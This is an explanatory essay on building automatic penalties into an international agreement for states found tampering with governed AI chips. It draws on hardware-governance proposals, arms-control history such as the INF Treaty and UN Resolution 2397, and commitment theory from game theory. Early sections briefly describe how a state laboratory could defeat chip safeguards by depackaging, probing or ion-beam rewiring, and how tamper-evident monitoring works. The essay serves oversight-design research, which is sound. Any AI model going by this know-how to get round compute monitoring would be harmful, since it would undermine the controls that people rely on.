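# Automatic penalties for tampering with governed AI chips

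## Why might detected tampering with AI chips go unpunished?

An automatic penalty is one that the parties to an agreement fix in advance and that takes effect after a defined event unless someone acts to stop it. One proposal would build such penalties into an agreement between states to limit AI development. The agreement would rely on governed chips, which are AI chips with built-in safeguards that report or limit how their owners use them. If inspectors established that a state had tampered with the safeguards, physically or through software, in order to defeat them, the penalty would follow without a new political decision. No such agreement exists yet. The proposal responds to a problem seen in arms control since at least the 1920s, when states catch a rival cheating and then do little about it.

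### What governed chips can and cannot do

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. That makes chips easier to control than data or software, which anyone can copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several safeguards that designers could add to chips. A chip could produce a verifiable record of how much computation it had done. It could show roughly where it was by answering coded challenges from servers in known places, since the delay before each answer limits how far away the chip can be. It could also require an operating licence, a cryptographic permission that covers a set amount of work, and slow down or stop when the licence expired unless it received a new one.

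Much of this technology exists only as proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already carries secret keys and checks that its low-level software is genuine. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and the features do not protect the chip from someone who can open it.

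Chip security usually protects the owner, but the owner of a governed AI chip may be the attacker, with the chip in its hands. A state also has specialised laboratories, where it could strip off a chip's packaging, read its signals with fine probes or rewire its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a flaw planted in the design or at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker who wants to get a powerful AI model out of the controlled system may have to compromise only one device.

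Ansari proposes the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material, under which a state's interference should leave evidence for inspectors to find, even if the chip cannot be made unbreakable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras where the chips run, and would require states to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Aarne and Petrie add a registry of chips, random checks on chips in use, and laboratory tests on a sample of new ones. If testers examine a fraction p of new devices and an attacker has compromised n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one device in a thousand sampled and a thousand compromised, the chance is about 63%.

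Once tampering is detected, someone still has to act on it. Aarne and Petrie mostly discuss detection because they assume that retaliation can deter any attack inspectors can detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the technical measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and note that their analysis does not specify the response to a detected violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise presents its mechanisms as ways to detect violations, with investigation and enforcement left to governments.

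The gap between detection and punishment also matters for engineering. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open attackers, who do not mind being discovered. Evidence of tampering deters only covert attackers, and a state has little reason to stay covert if discovery has no consequences.

### Iklé's question

In 1960, governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate concerned how to detect secret tests. The American strategist Fred Iklé objected that detection deters only a violator who expects to lose by being caught. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument first in a memorandum for the research institute RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?". According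 to the article, a state will cheat despite good inspections if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

Suppose a state gains G by tampering, and inspectors detect it with probability p. If they do, the enforcing state (the state or group of states that would impose the penalty) responds with probability q, and the response causes the violator a loss of L. Tampering benefits the violator on average whenever G is greater than p × q × L. Better inspections raise p, but this makes almost no difference if q is close to zero.

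Iklé considered four kinds of consequence. He had little faith in the first, world opinion, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Chip tampering would probably stir the public even less than a nuclear test, because the evidence would be technical and partly secret.

Iklé next considered the injured country's political reaction, including economic sanctions. He expected such measures to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured government would find other long-term policies more promising than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

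The third kind was military measures that restore the balance, leaving the injured country where it would have been without the agreement. In a chip agreement, the enforcing state would do this by dropping its own limits and catching up. Iklé summed up the flaw in this from the cheater's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Such a response only takes away the cheater's gain, so L equals G, and cheating is worthwhile as long as there is any chance of escaping detection or response.

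The remaining option was to go beyond restoration and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. If inspectors catch 90% of violations and the enforcing state acts on half of those, the penalty has to be more than twice the violator's gain to deter violations. Iklé thought only this kind of threat would deter reliably. He acknowledged that the injured country would have to accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race, and show beforehand that it was ready to do so.

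### Why states hold back

Later history mostly supports Iklé's pessimism. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar dispute ended in compliance without a war, and it took six years. The study covers only cases in which a state had cheated, so it cannot show how often fear of consequences keeps states honest. It is better evidence of why governments hesitate to act on violations they know about. Their reasons differ in ways that matter for an automatic penalty.

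Fear of retaliation is the reason the proposal addresses most directly. A government that punishes a powerful rival has to expect retaliation and possibly escalation, in which each side responds to the other's measure with a stronger one. If leaders have committed to a penalty in advance, they no longer have to decide whether to provoke the rival, and the target state (the state held responsible for the tampering) gains less by threatening them during that decision. The target state can still use any means it has to retaliate after the penalty is imposed.

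Tampering might also go unpunished because governments doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, and Roberts traces some of their later distrust of American evidence to that episode. Roberts also suspects that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. An automatic penalty can't settle such doubts, because it takes effect only after a formal finding that a particular party tampered. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates monitoring, which gathers data, from verification, which is a political judgement about what the data mean. If the penalty is automatic, governments reluctant to punish will dispute that judgement instead. Doubt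 may go deeper with chips because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, states may distrust the monitoring itself even if nobody has subverted it.

Allies disagree about enforcement for reasons of their own. Britain had some sympathy with German complaints about Versailles while France wanted strict enforcement, and Germany exploited the difference. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. The Krasnoyarsk dispute involved only two parties, and Koch and colleagues doubt that America's allies would have held out for six years had they been parties too. An automatic penalty could help because states would agree on it before they knew whose violation it would punish. A state with doubts would then have to stop the penalty instead of just withholding support. Automatic penalties would help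 less once they were in force and each ally had to carry out its share.

Commercial interests can also keep violations from being punished. Within a few years of the Gulf War, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume normal, profitable relations with Iraq. If a rule fixes the penalty in advance, exporters have no later decision on whether to impose it that they can try to influence. They can still lobby for exemptions, or for customs officers to ignore violations.

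Governments may also leave tampering unpunished because they fear that a penalty would end the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published the study by Koch and colleagues, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it puts the survival of the arms control process first. The institute criticizes arms control with hostile states, but supporters of arms control have given the same reason for restraint. An automatic penalty could ease this worry if it were a normal part of how the agreement worked and left the rest in force, but not if it ended the agreement.

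Koch and colleagues would rank unequal motivation above all of these reasons. In three of their four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. A rule written in advance can help a government act despite brief hesitation, but it is unlikely to last for years once the government no longer wants it.

### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

Several of these reasons applied at once in the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. This 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Some in Washington wanted to leave the treaty or start work on the same kind of missile. Others wanted to retaliate through New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

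*How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton, 2014) opposed both withdrawing from the treaty and retaliating through New START. Acton argued that the United States did not need the banned missiles because it already had similar ones at sea and on aircraft. Russia had complained about the treaty for a decade, so an American withdrawal would do it a favour, and a Russian deployment would then alarm America's allies. Retaliation through New START might lead Russia to suspend the inspections and data exchanges that gave the United States its best information about Russian forces. That last argument reflects a fear of escalation, while the others concern military need, allies and the value of preserving the treaty.

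Acton suggested that the United States deny Russia any benefit by announcing that it would test a new system for tracking cruise missiles in Eastern Europe unless Russia took corrective action within about six months. This comes close to a penalty with a deadline, but the US government would still have had to decide to run the test when the six months ended.

In 2015, the Obama administration was considering economic measures and a range of military options, but Koch and colleagues found no public action. The Trump administration decided to pursue a nuclear-armed cruise missile for use at sea, partly in response. On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* attributes the decision to continued Russian denials and the lack of other options. Formal withdrawal began on February 1, 2019. Putin promised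 a "symmetrical" response and suspended Russia's own obligations on March 4, and the treaty ended that August.

Fear of escalation was only one of the motives for the years of delay, and nothing here shows that it was the main one. Acton wrote as an outside analyst, so his essay is evidence of the arguments in circulation but not of what mattered most to officials. The eventual response was restorative in Iklé's sense. It freed the United States to build the missiles that Russia had already tested, but it also released Russia from a treaty it disliked. An automatic penalty might have shortened the delay, but only if the parties had agreed beforehand on a measure that hurt the violator without ending the treaty, and on who could rule that Russia had broken it even if Russia denied doing so.

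The proposal for governed chips is to write the penalty into the agreement in advance, so that a finding of tampering triggers it unless someone acts to stop it. The enforcing state would then no longer have to choose between confronting a rival and letting the matter drop. It is unclear whether this would remove the danger of escalation or only mean that the state no longer weighs that danger before the penalty applies.

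## How can giving up a choice make a penalty believable?

A government that would rather not punish a violation can still make its threat believable, but it must first ensure that it cannot avoid punishing, or that failing to punish would leave it worse off than punishing. Game theorists call this commitment. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and developed it in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He later quoted its central claim in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

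Some threats need no commitment, such as a shop's threat to match a competitor's price cut, which it would do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. The threat to penalise a powerful state for tampering with governed chips may well be one of these, because the penalty brings retaliation and does not undo the tampering. The enforcing state still has a reason to bind itself, because a more certain penalty is a better deterrent, and a threat that deters does not have to be carried out.

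Schelling gave everyday examples. Some police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that nobody could erase. An officer who wrote down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let the driver off, so the driver gained nothing by making threats. Time locks on bank vaults serve much the same purpose, and many universities barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. A treaty that fixed the penalty for tampering would similarly protect the enforcing state's leaders.

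### A numerical example

Suppose the target state gains 3 from tampering and loses 5 if it is punished. The enforcing state loses 1 if it leaves the tampering unpunished. If it punishes, the target state retaliates, and the enforcing state's total loss rises to 3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem Iklé raised.

| Outcome | Target state | Enforcing state |
|---|---|---|
| Target state complies | 0 | 0 |
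| Target state tampers, no penalty | 3 | −1 |
| Target state tampers, penalty follows | −2 | −3 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. Here the enforcing state decides last. Once the target state has tampered, the enforcing state loses 3 by punishing and 1 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The target state can predict this, so it compares 3 for tampering with 0 for complying, and tampers. The penalty is harsh enough that it would deter the target state if the target state expected it to be imposed.

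Suppose that before the target state decides, the enforcing state binds itself to punish tampering. The target state now gets −2 if it tampers and 0 if it complies, so it complies. The penalty never takes effect, and the enforcing state gets 0 instead of −1. It does better because it has given up the option of doing nothing, which it would otherwise have chosen after the target state tampered.

An imperfect commitment can still deter tampering. If the target state believes the penalty will follow tampering with probability r, its expected payoff from tampering is 3 − 5r, which is negative once r is above 60%. If inspectors miss one violation in ten, the penalty has to follow more than two-thirds of the violations they catch.

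The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same difficulty in ordinary economic policy, where nobody is trying to defeat the government. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they showed that a government's best plan often stops being the best once other people have acted. In one of their examples, a government that does not want houses on a flood plain declares that it will build no dams to protect them. If people build houses there anyway, protecting them becomes sensible, and people who foresee this will build. In later work on taxation, Kydland and Prescott described a government that recalculates its best plan partway through, taking its past decisions as given, and arrives at a different plan from the one it started with. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2004) describes it as a fundamental problem for many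 policy decisions.

In the tampering game, punishment is the best plan when the treaty is signed but a bad one once tampering is found. Even a competent and sincere government would face this problem. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to follow rules instead of making a new choice each time. But a government that can change the rule without consequence once tampering is found still has the choice it was supposed to give up.

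### What the target state has to believe

The target state has to know of the commitment before it decides whether to tamper. A treaty easily meets this condition, since the target state has signed it. Timing may be a bigger problem. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before the other side makes the threat. If a state compromised its chips before the treaty took effect, the penalty could deter only continued use of those chips.

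The target state also has to believe that the enforcing state cannot easily undo the commitment. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling thought this might intimidate somebody but did not want American deterrence to depend on such performances. Moscow would expect Washington to reconsider and allow "one more chance". To be believed, the United States had to put itself in a position where it could not help reacting, or where not reacting would do it overwhelming harm.

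Loopholes weaken a commitment for the same reason. If a threat's limits are not defined objectively, both sides will later want to conclude that the violator has not crossed them. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for post-war Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible and attaching penalties to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. For governed chips, this favours penalising a broken seal or a refused inspection over penalising an intention to train a forbidden model.

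Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. A donor's threat to end all aid may not be believable, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, the first few cuts will persuade it without doing much damage. The same approach would suit minor tampering, but a small penalty cannot deter a state that expects a large gain from one successful violation.

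Even a believable penalty works only if the target state can comply. Schelling's argument depended on the Soviet leaders understanding the consequences and having control over themselves. A national government may not control every laboratory, military unit or company that has access to its chips. A penalty gives the government a reason to supervise them more closely, but cannot stop tampering that its leaders neither ordered nor knew about.

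Finally, the target state has to trust that it will escape the penalty if it complies. Schelling treated this assurance as a promise, and considered promises as hard to make convincing as threats. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because it allows others to lend the corporation money. An enforcing state might similarly have to accept some way for the target state to hold it to account for a false accusation. In the numerical example, suppose that the penalty follows tampering 80% of the time but also falls on a compliant state 30% of the time. The expected penalty is then 4 for tampering and 1.5 for complying. Tampering adds only 2.5 to the expected penalty, which is less than the 3 the target state gains from it, so the target state tampers.

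### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show other states that they are serious. They can tie their hands, which means creating a consequence that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops.

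Suppose the enforcing state in the numerical example spends s on inspectors and laboratories. If the target state tampers, the enforcing state ends up with −3 − s if it punishes and −1 − s if it does not. It still prefers not to punish, because it has spent the money either way. The spending may show that the government cares more about tampering than outsiders thought, but it does not give a government with these payoffs a reason to punish.

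Now suppose the enforcing state has committed itself in advance to punishing, so that if it fails to punish, it loses an extra amount c through damage to its reputation, broken agreements or political trouble at home. Doing nothing leaves it with −1 − c, which is worse than the −3 from punishing whenever c is more than 2. In general, c has to be larger than the harm from retaliation. If c is only 1, the enforcing state still does nothing and now loses 2 instead of 1, so a commitment too weak to deter tampering leaves it worse off than no commitment.

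Some preparations work in both ways. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves a country's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive if the crisis continues. An enforcing state could similarly stockpile goods that the target state might withhold in retaliation. If this reduced the harm from retaliation from 2 to 1, a value of c just over 1 would be enough.

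An automatic penalty is mainly a way of tying hands. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a higher risk of war, because a leader who has tied their hands and meets resistance cannot easily back down.

### Punishment in repeated dealings

The numerical example covers a single encounter, while states deal with one another for decades. In a repeated game, the prospect of losing future cooperation can enforce an agreement without outside commitment. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other loses 1. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

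Over many rounds, the players can use a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until somebody cheats and then cheating forever. A cheater then gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent cooperation is worth 2 ÷ (1 − δ) and cheating is worth 3, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least one-third. The threat is credible in the usual sense, because once one player has started cheating forever, the other has no reason to cooperate.

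Farrell and Maskin doubted that real players would carry out the trigger strategy. After one player cheats, it gives both players 0 in every round, while they could get 2 each by resuming cooperation. The injured player might well propose this. But if both expect to renegotiate, a player can cheat once, keep the gain and resume cooperation, so the threat no longer deters. Schelling had noticed the same weakness. Once a threat has failed, both parties have an interest in undoing it, although they disagree about how.

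In arms control, the trigger strategy is to leave a treaty when the other side breaks it. Farrell and Maskin's argument helps explain why governments put off leaving a treaty they still value. A violator that expects this delay has less to fear.

Farrell and Maskin solve this problem with a punishment that does not hurt the punisher. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who has cheated must cooperate for a time while the other player cheats. The injured player gets 3 per round instead of 2, so has no reason to agree to cancel the punishment. The offender gets −1 instead of 2, and this loss of 3 in a single round outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating unless the offender cares very little about the future. The offender accepts the punishment because cooperation resumes afterwards, whereas resisting restarts the punishment.

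This does not work in every game. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that set prices for the same product and want to share the largest possible joint profit. The firms can sustain this only if each gets at least almost a third of the profit. If one firm's share is smaller, the other can't punish it effectively without giving up some of its own large share. A very unequal agreement on AI chips might be hard to enforce for a similar reason. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* also assumes two players who each see everything the other has done, so it doesn't address how to detect hidden tampering.

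Payments between the players can widen the range of workable punishments. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, proved that if the players are patient and have enough wealth to transfer, some equilibrium always survives renegotiation. In a chip agreement, the payment might be a deposit that the target state forfeits to the enforcing state. In the numerical example, a payment of more than 2 would outweigh the harm from retaliation, so the enforcing state would punish without any commitment. But the payment would also tempt it to accuse states that had complied.

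### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Tying hands works only if failing to act would hurt whoever made the threat. Political scientists have mostly studied one such harm, the loss of public support when a leader makes a threat and then backs down, which they call an audience cost.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments inside public opinion surveys to test whether leaders lose approval at home when they make a threat and don't carry it out. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out from the start. In another, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the threat. Tomz found this loss of approval across a wide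 range of conditions, and it grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

Party loyalty does not seem to cancel the effect. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for threatening another country and then backing down.

These experiments show that audience costs exist, but a commitment needs those costs to be large enough. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck objected that Tomz had not compared the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The same objection applies to penalties for chip tampering. If voters dislike an empty threat but would dislike a trade war more, a leader who cares about votes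 will still back down.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. One reason they give is that leaders consider it imprudent to commit themselves unambiguously, and usually leave open when, where and how they will respond. Leaders who later want to back down can argue that the opponent's act was not the kind they meant, or that a token measure has fulfilled the threat. Another is that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches what the leader said, and care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also doubt that authoritarian governments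 understand audience costs well enough for the costs to influence them.

The evidence is hard to interpret because leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff will avoid bluffing, so if audience costs work well, historians should rarely see them imposed. Snyder and Borghard tried to get around this by examining what leaders considered during each crisis, and there too they found little sign of the mechanism. On this evidence, an enforcing state should not count on voters to hold it to an automatic penalty. Voters who already wanted to punish the target state might insist on the penalty, but a government under that pressure has less need of a rule.

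A treaty rule differs from a leader's statement in a crisis because the treaty can define the violation and the response, which removes many of the excuses that Snyder and Borghard list. But their finding that leaders prefer to stay flexible suggests that governments will resist signing such a treaty or insist on exceptions.

Audience costs may be even weaker when the enforcing state is not a democracy. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, since citizens cannot punish a failure they never hear about. Any party to a chip agreement might have to enforce it, including states without a free press. Those states' commitments would have to rest on something else, such as how other governments or powerful people within the regime would react.

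Advanced AI could also make the ordinary political consequences of breaking a promise look small. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the country. They add that a loss that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far more powerful, and that the leaders who make a promise may change their minds or be replaced. The last two problems also affect penalties for tampering, because a target state that expected a decisive military advantage would have far more than 3 to gain, and the enforcing government that found the tampering might not be the one that signed the treaty.

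### Can a sovereign state bind itself?

Penalties mostly cannot be literally automatic, the way a time lock on a vault is, because states make their own laws. A government can repeal a statute, withdraw from a treaty or ignore either one, and no higher authority will force it to punish a rival.

In the numerical example, the threat is believable if failing to punish lowers the enforcing state's payoff by more than 2, even if the penalty is not literally automatic. A rule can create part of this loss. Without one, a government can let tampering pass by postponing a decision, and nobody has to take responsibility. Under the rule, somebody has to stop the penalty openly, perhaps by winning a vote or breaking the treaty, which takes time, gives opponents something to attack, and shows other potential violators that the rule can be set aside.

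Schelling described a negotiation in which a law fixes the American position. Congress could amend the law but will not meet in time to do so before the talks end, so other governments can see that the American negotiators cannot give way. The same kind of delay would make a tampering penalty more believable if it took effect within days of a finding of tampering, especially if a repeal took months.

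A commitment can also be harder to escape when it is made to many parties. Schelling noted that a commitment binds only if the adversary cannot release the committed party from it, and that such commitments are usually made to a third party. In one example, a house buyer makes a large bet with someone else against paying more than a certain price, and so can't afford to go higher. If the buyer has made only one bet, the seller can try to get the other bettor to release the buyer from it. If the buyer has bet with many people, bringing them all into the bargain may cost too much. Similarly, if an enforcing state in a treaty with several members had an obligation to all of them to impose the penalty, it could not settle privately with the target state.

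A government can still avoid these consequences without repealing the rule. It can decline to find that a violation occurred, or interpret the violation so narrowly that the rule does not apply. Schelling's warning about discretion therefore also applies to the steps before the penalty. The target state can also weaken the rule by threatening retaliation. Suppose repealing or ignoring the rule would do the enforcing state 3 units of harm. The rule holds if the target state can credibly threaten 2 units of harm, but fails if it can credibly threaten 4. The most powerful states can threaten the most harm, so a rule that binds the enforcing state against an ordinary violator may not bind it against a major rival.

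## Which steps from alarm to penalty can be made automatic?

There are six steps between a tripped sensor and a penalty. Under ordinary diplomacy, someone makes a decision at each step, so a government that would rather not punish a rival has several chances to avoid doing so.

| Step | What happens | Who ordinarily decides | What could replace the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A sensor, camera or failed check points to possible tampering | Inspectors or intelligence officials choose whether to report it | Equipment sends every alarm to all parties |
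| Finding | Somebody formally concludes that tampering happened and who is responsible | Each government, for itself | A technical body applies agreed tests by a deadline |
| Invocation | A state starts the penalty procedure | The government that would face retaliation | The finding itself starts the procedure |
| Legal effect | The penalty becomes binding | A council, cabinet or legislature votes | The penalty becomes binding on a fixed date unless a vote stops it |
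| Execution | Customs officers, banks and suppliers carry out the penalty | Each government and many companies | A third party already holds a deposit, or the chip stops working |
| Lifting | The penalty ends | The states that imposed it | The penalty ends on a fixed date, or once inspectors confirm a repair |

Alarms are the easiest step to automate, but people still choose what counts as an alarm and who receives it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers three kinds of organisation that could check exported chips: the US export control agency, exporters and accredited auditors. If a rule relies on exporters to report their customers, they have a reason not to, because they may lose later sales.

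The finding is much harder to automate. A sensor can show that somebody opened a chip's casing, but not whether that person was a thief, a careless technician or an employee of a military laboratory. A treaty can name the experts who examine the chip, specify their tests and set a deadline, but somebody still has to judge who was responsible. The treaty can also apply the penalty to a refused inspection, which is easier to establish.

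A state that files a complaint to start the penalty procedure singles itself out for retaliation. No government has to take that risk if a finding of tampering starts the procedure automatically.

The rule also needs a default for when a penalty ends. If a penalty lasts until every party agrees to end it, one hostile government can keep it in force, and the target state gains nothing by repairing the damage. If it expires after six months, the enforcing state has to be willing to renew it. Many governments would also want a waiver, which is a legal power to suspend or cancel a penalty. If a leader can use the waiver without giving reasons, the leader regains most of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

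Suppose that after a genuine alarm there is an 80% chance that governments go ahead with each of four steps: the finding, the invocation, the legal effect and the execution. The penalty then follows 41% of the time. If invocation and legal effect become automatic, the figure rises to 64%, slightly less than the two-thirds needed in the earlier numerical example. The real improvement could be smaller, because a government that wants to avoid the penalty can concentrate its resistance on the two remaining decisions.

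### Four legal forms

A legislature can pass a law requiring its own government to impose a listed penalty, such as a ban on selling chips to the target state, once the government makes a defined finding. This makes the legal effect automatic, but only in that country. The same government usually makes the finding, so it can avoid imposing the penalty by delaying the finding.

Under a reversed default, the penalty takes effect unless the parties decide to prevent it. The snapback clause for UN sanctions on Iran worked this way. The strength of a reversed default depends on the voting rule. Suppose five parties, including the target state, decide by consensus. The target state can block a penalty alone if imposing it requires consensus, but has to persuade all four others if stopping it requires consensus.

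A promise to act later makes no step automatic. The parties declare that a violation will have consequences, but decide whether to impose them only after a violation happens. Governments can easily sign such a promise because it postpones their disagreements.

Most of the work of carrying out a penalty can be done before any violation if each party deposits money or other assets with a third party when it joins. A party found in breach forfeits its deposit, so the penalty doesn't depend on customs officers or exporters. However, the penalty can't be larger than the deposit, and the third party has to be beyond the target state's reach. Paying forfeited deposits into a common fund would give the enforcing state less reason to make false accusations, but that state would then get no compensation for any retaliation.

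### Resolution 2397 and North Korea's oil

A promise to act later can look like an automatic penalty. In December 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2397, which tightened sanctions on North Korea after a long-range missile test. In paragraph 28, the Council expressed only its "determination" to take significant measures after any further nuclear test or launch. It went further for a nuclear test or the launch of an intercontinental missile, deciding that it "will take action to restrict further the export" of petroleum to North Korea.

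The event was fairly well defined, but the Council did not set the size of the cut or a date for it, or name anyone to certify that a launch had met the definition. Above all, the promised action required a new Council decision, which would need nine of the fifteen votes and which any of the five permanent members could veto.

The same resolution contained a more automatic rule, which capped North Korea's yearly imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels. An official of the Council's sanctions committee had to notify all states when deliveries reached 75%, 90% and 95% of the cap. At 95%, states had to stop deliveries for the rest of the year, without a further vote. The alarm was the weak point because the committee's running total relied on states to report their own deliveries, and the Council noted in the same resolution that North Korea was obtaining oil illegally from ships at sea.

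North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on March 24, 2022, and the United States announced the next day that it would propose new sanctions. *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the negotiations this required. The first American draft circulated to all members would have cut the caps on North Korea's oil imports by 50%. Some members objected that North Korea was already allowed less oil than it needed and that a deeper cut might punish its population, so the United States reduced the proposed cut to 25%. China and Russia opposed new sanctions from the first round of talks and apparently stayed away from the last. They offered to support a presidential statement, a formal Council declaration that would have imposed no sanctions.

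The final draft, reproduced in the *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022), cited paragraph 28. It would have lowered the yearly cap on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million and the cap on refined petroleum from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. It also contained measures that the Council had not promised in paragraph 28, including a ban on tobacco sales to North Korea and rules on cyberattacks. On May 26, thirteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it.

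China's representative argued that sanctions would not resolve the dispute and blamed the United States for failing to respond to North Korean concessions in 2018. Russia's representative called further sanctions inhumane and said that those imposed since 2006 had not brought security. Both objected to the penalty, so better evidence of the launch would not have answered their objections. The clause was not automatic because, as the American representative said before the vote, the Council could uphold its 2017 decision only by adopting a new resolution (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, 2022).

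The vetoes had some diplomatic consequences. Japan's UN mission pointed out that every permanent member had agreed to the 2017 clause. A rule adopted a month before the vote also required the General Assembly to debate any veto. The Assembly held the first such debate on June 8, where China and Russia defended their votes and did not change position.

Suppose the Council had instead written in 2017 that the crude oil cap would fall to 3 million barrels thirty days after a launch unless it voted otherwise. China and Russia would then have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France to stop the cut. They would almost certainly have failed. But they could still have ignored the lower cap, and China, North Korea's main oil supplier, would have had to carry out most of the cut. They might also have rejected such a clause in 2017, and the vague wording the Council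 adopted may have made the unanimous vote possible.

### Chips that disable themselves

Penalties usually depend on officials and companies in many countries to carry them out, but a governed chip could carry out some itself. The simplest method is for the chip to respond immediately to tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper evidence, which lets an inspector find traces later, from tamper responsiveness, in which the hardware immediately deletes its secrets or destroys itself.

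*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that responds to tampering. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, which monitors the chip and signs reports about its work with a private key. If sensors detect an attempt to interfere with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key, and the device can no longer produce reports that other parties would accept. The circuit could also blow many microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The circuit is not connected to the monitoring processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

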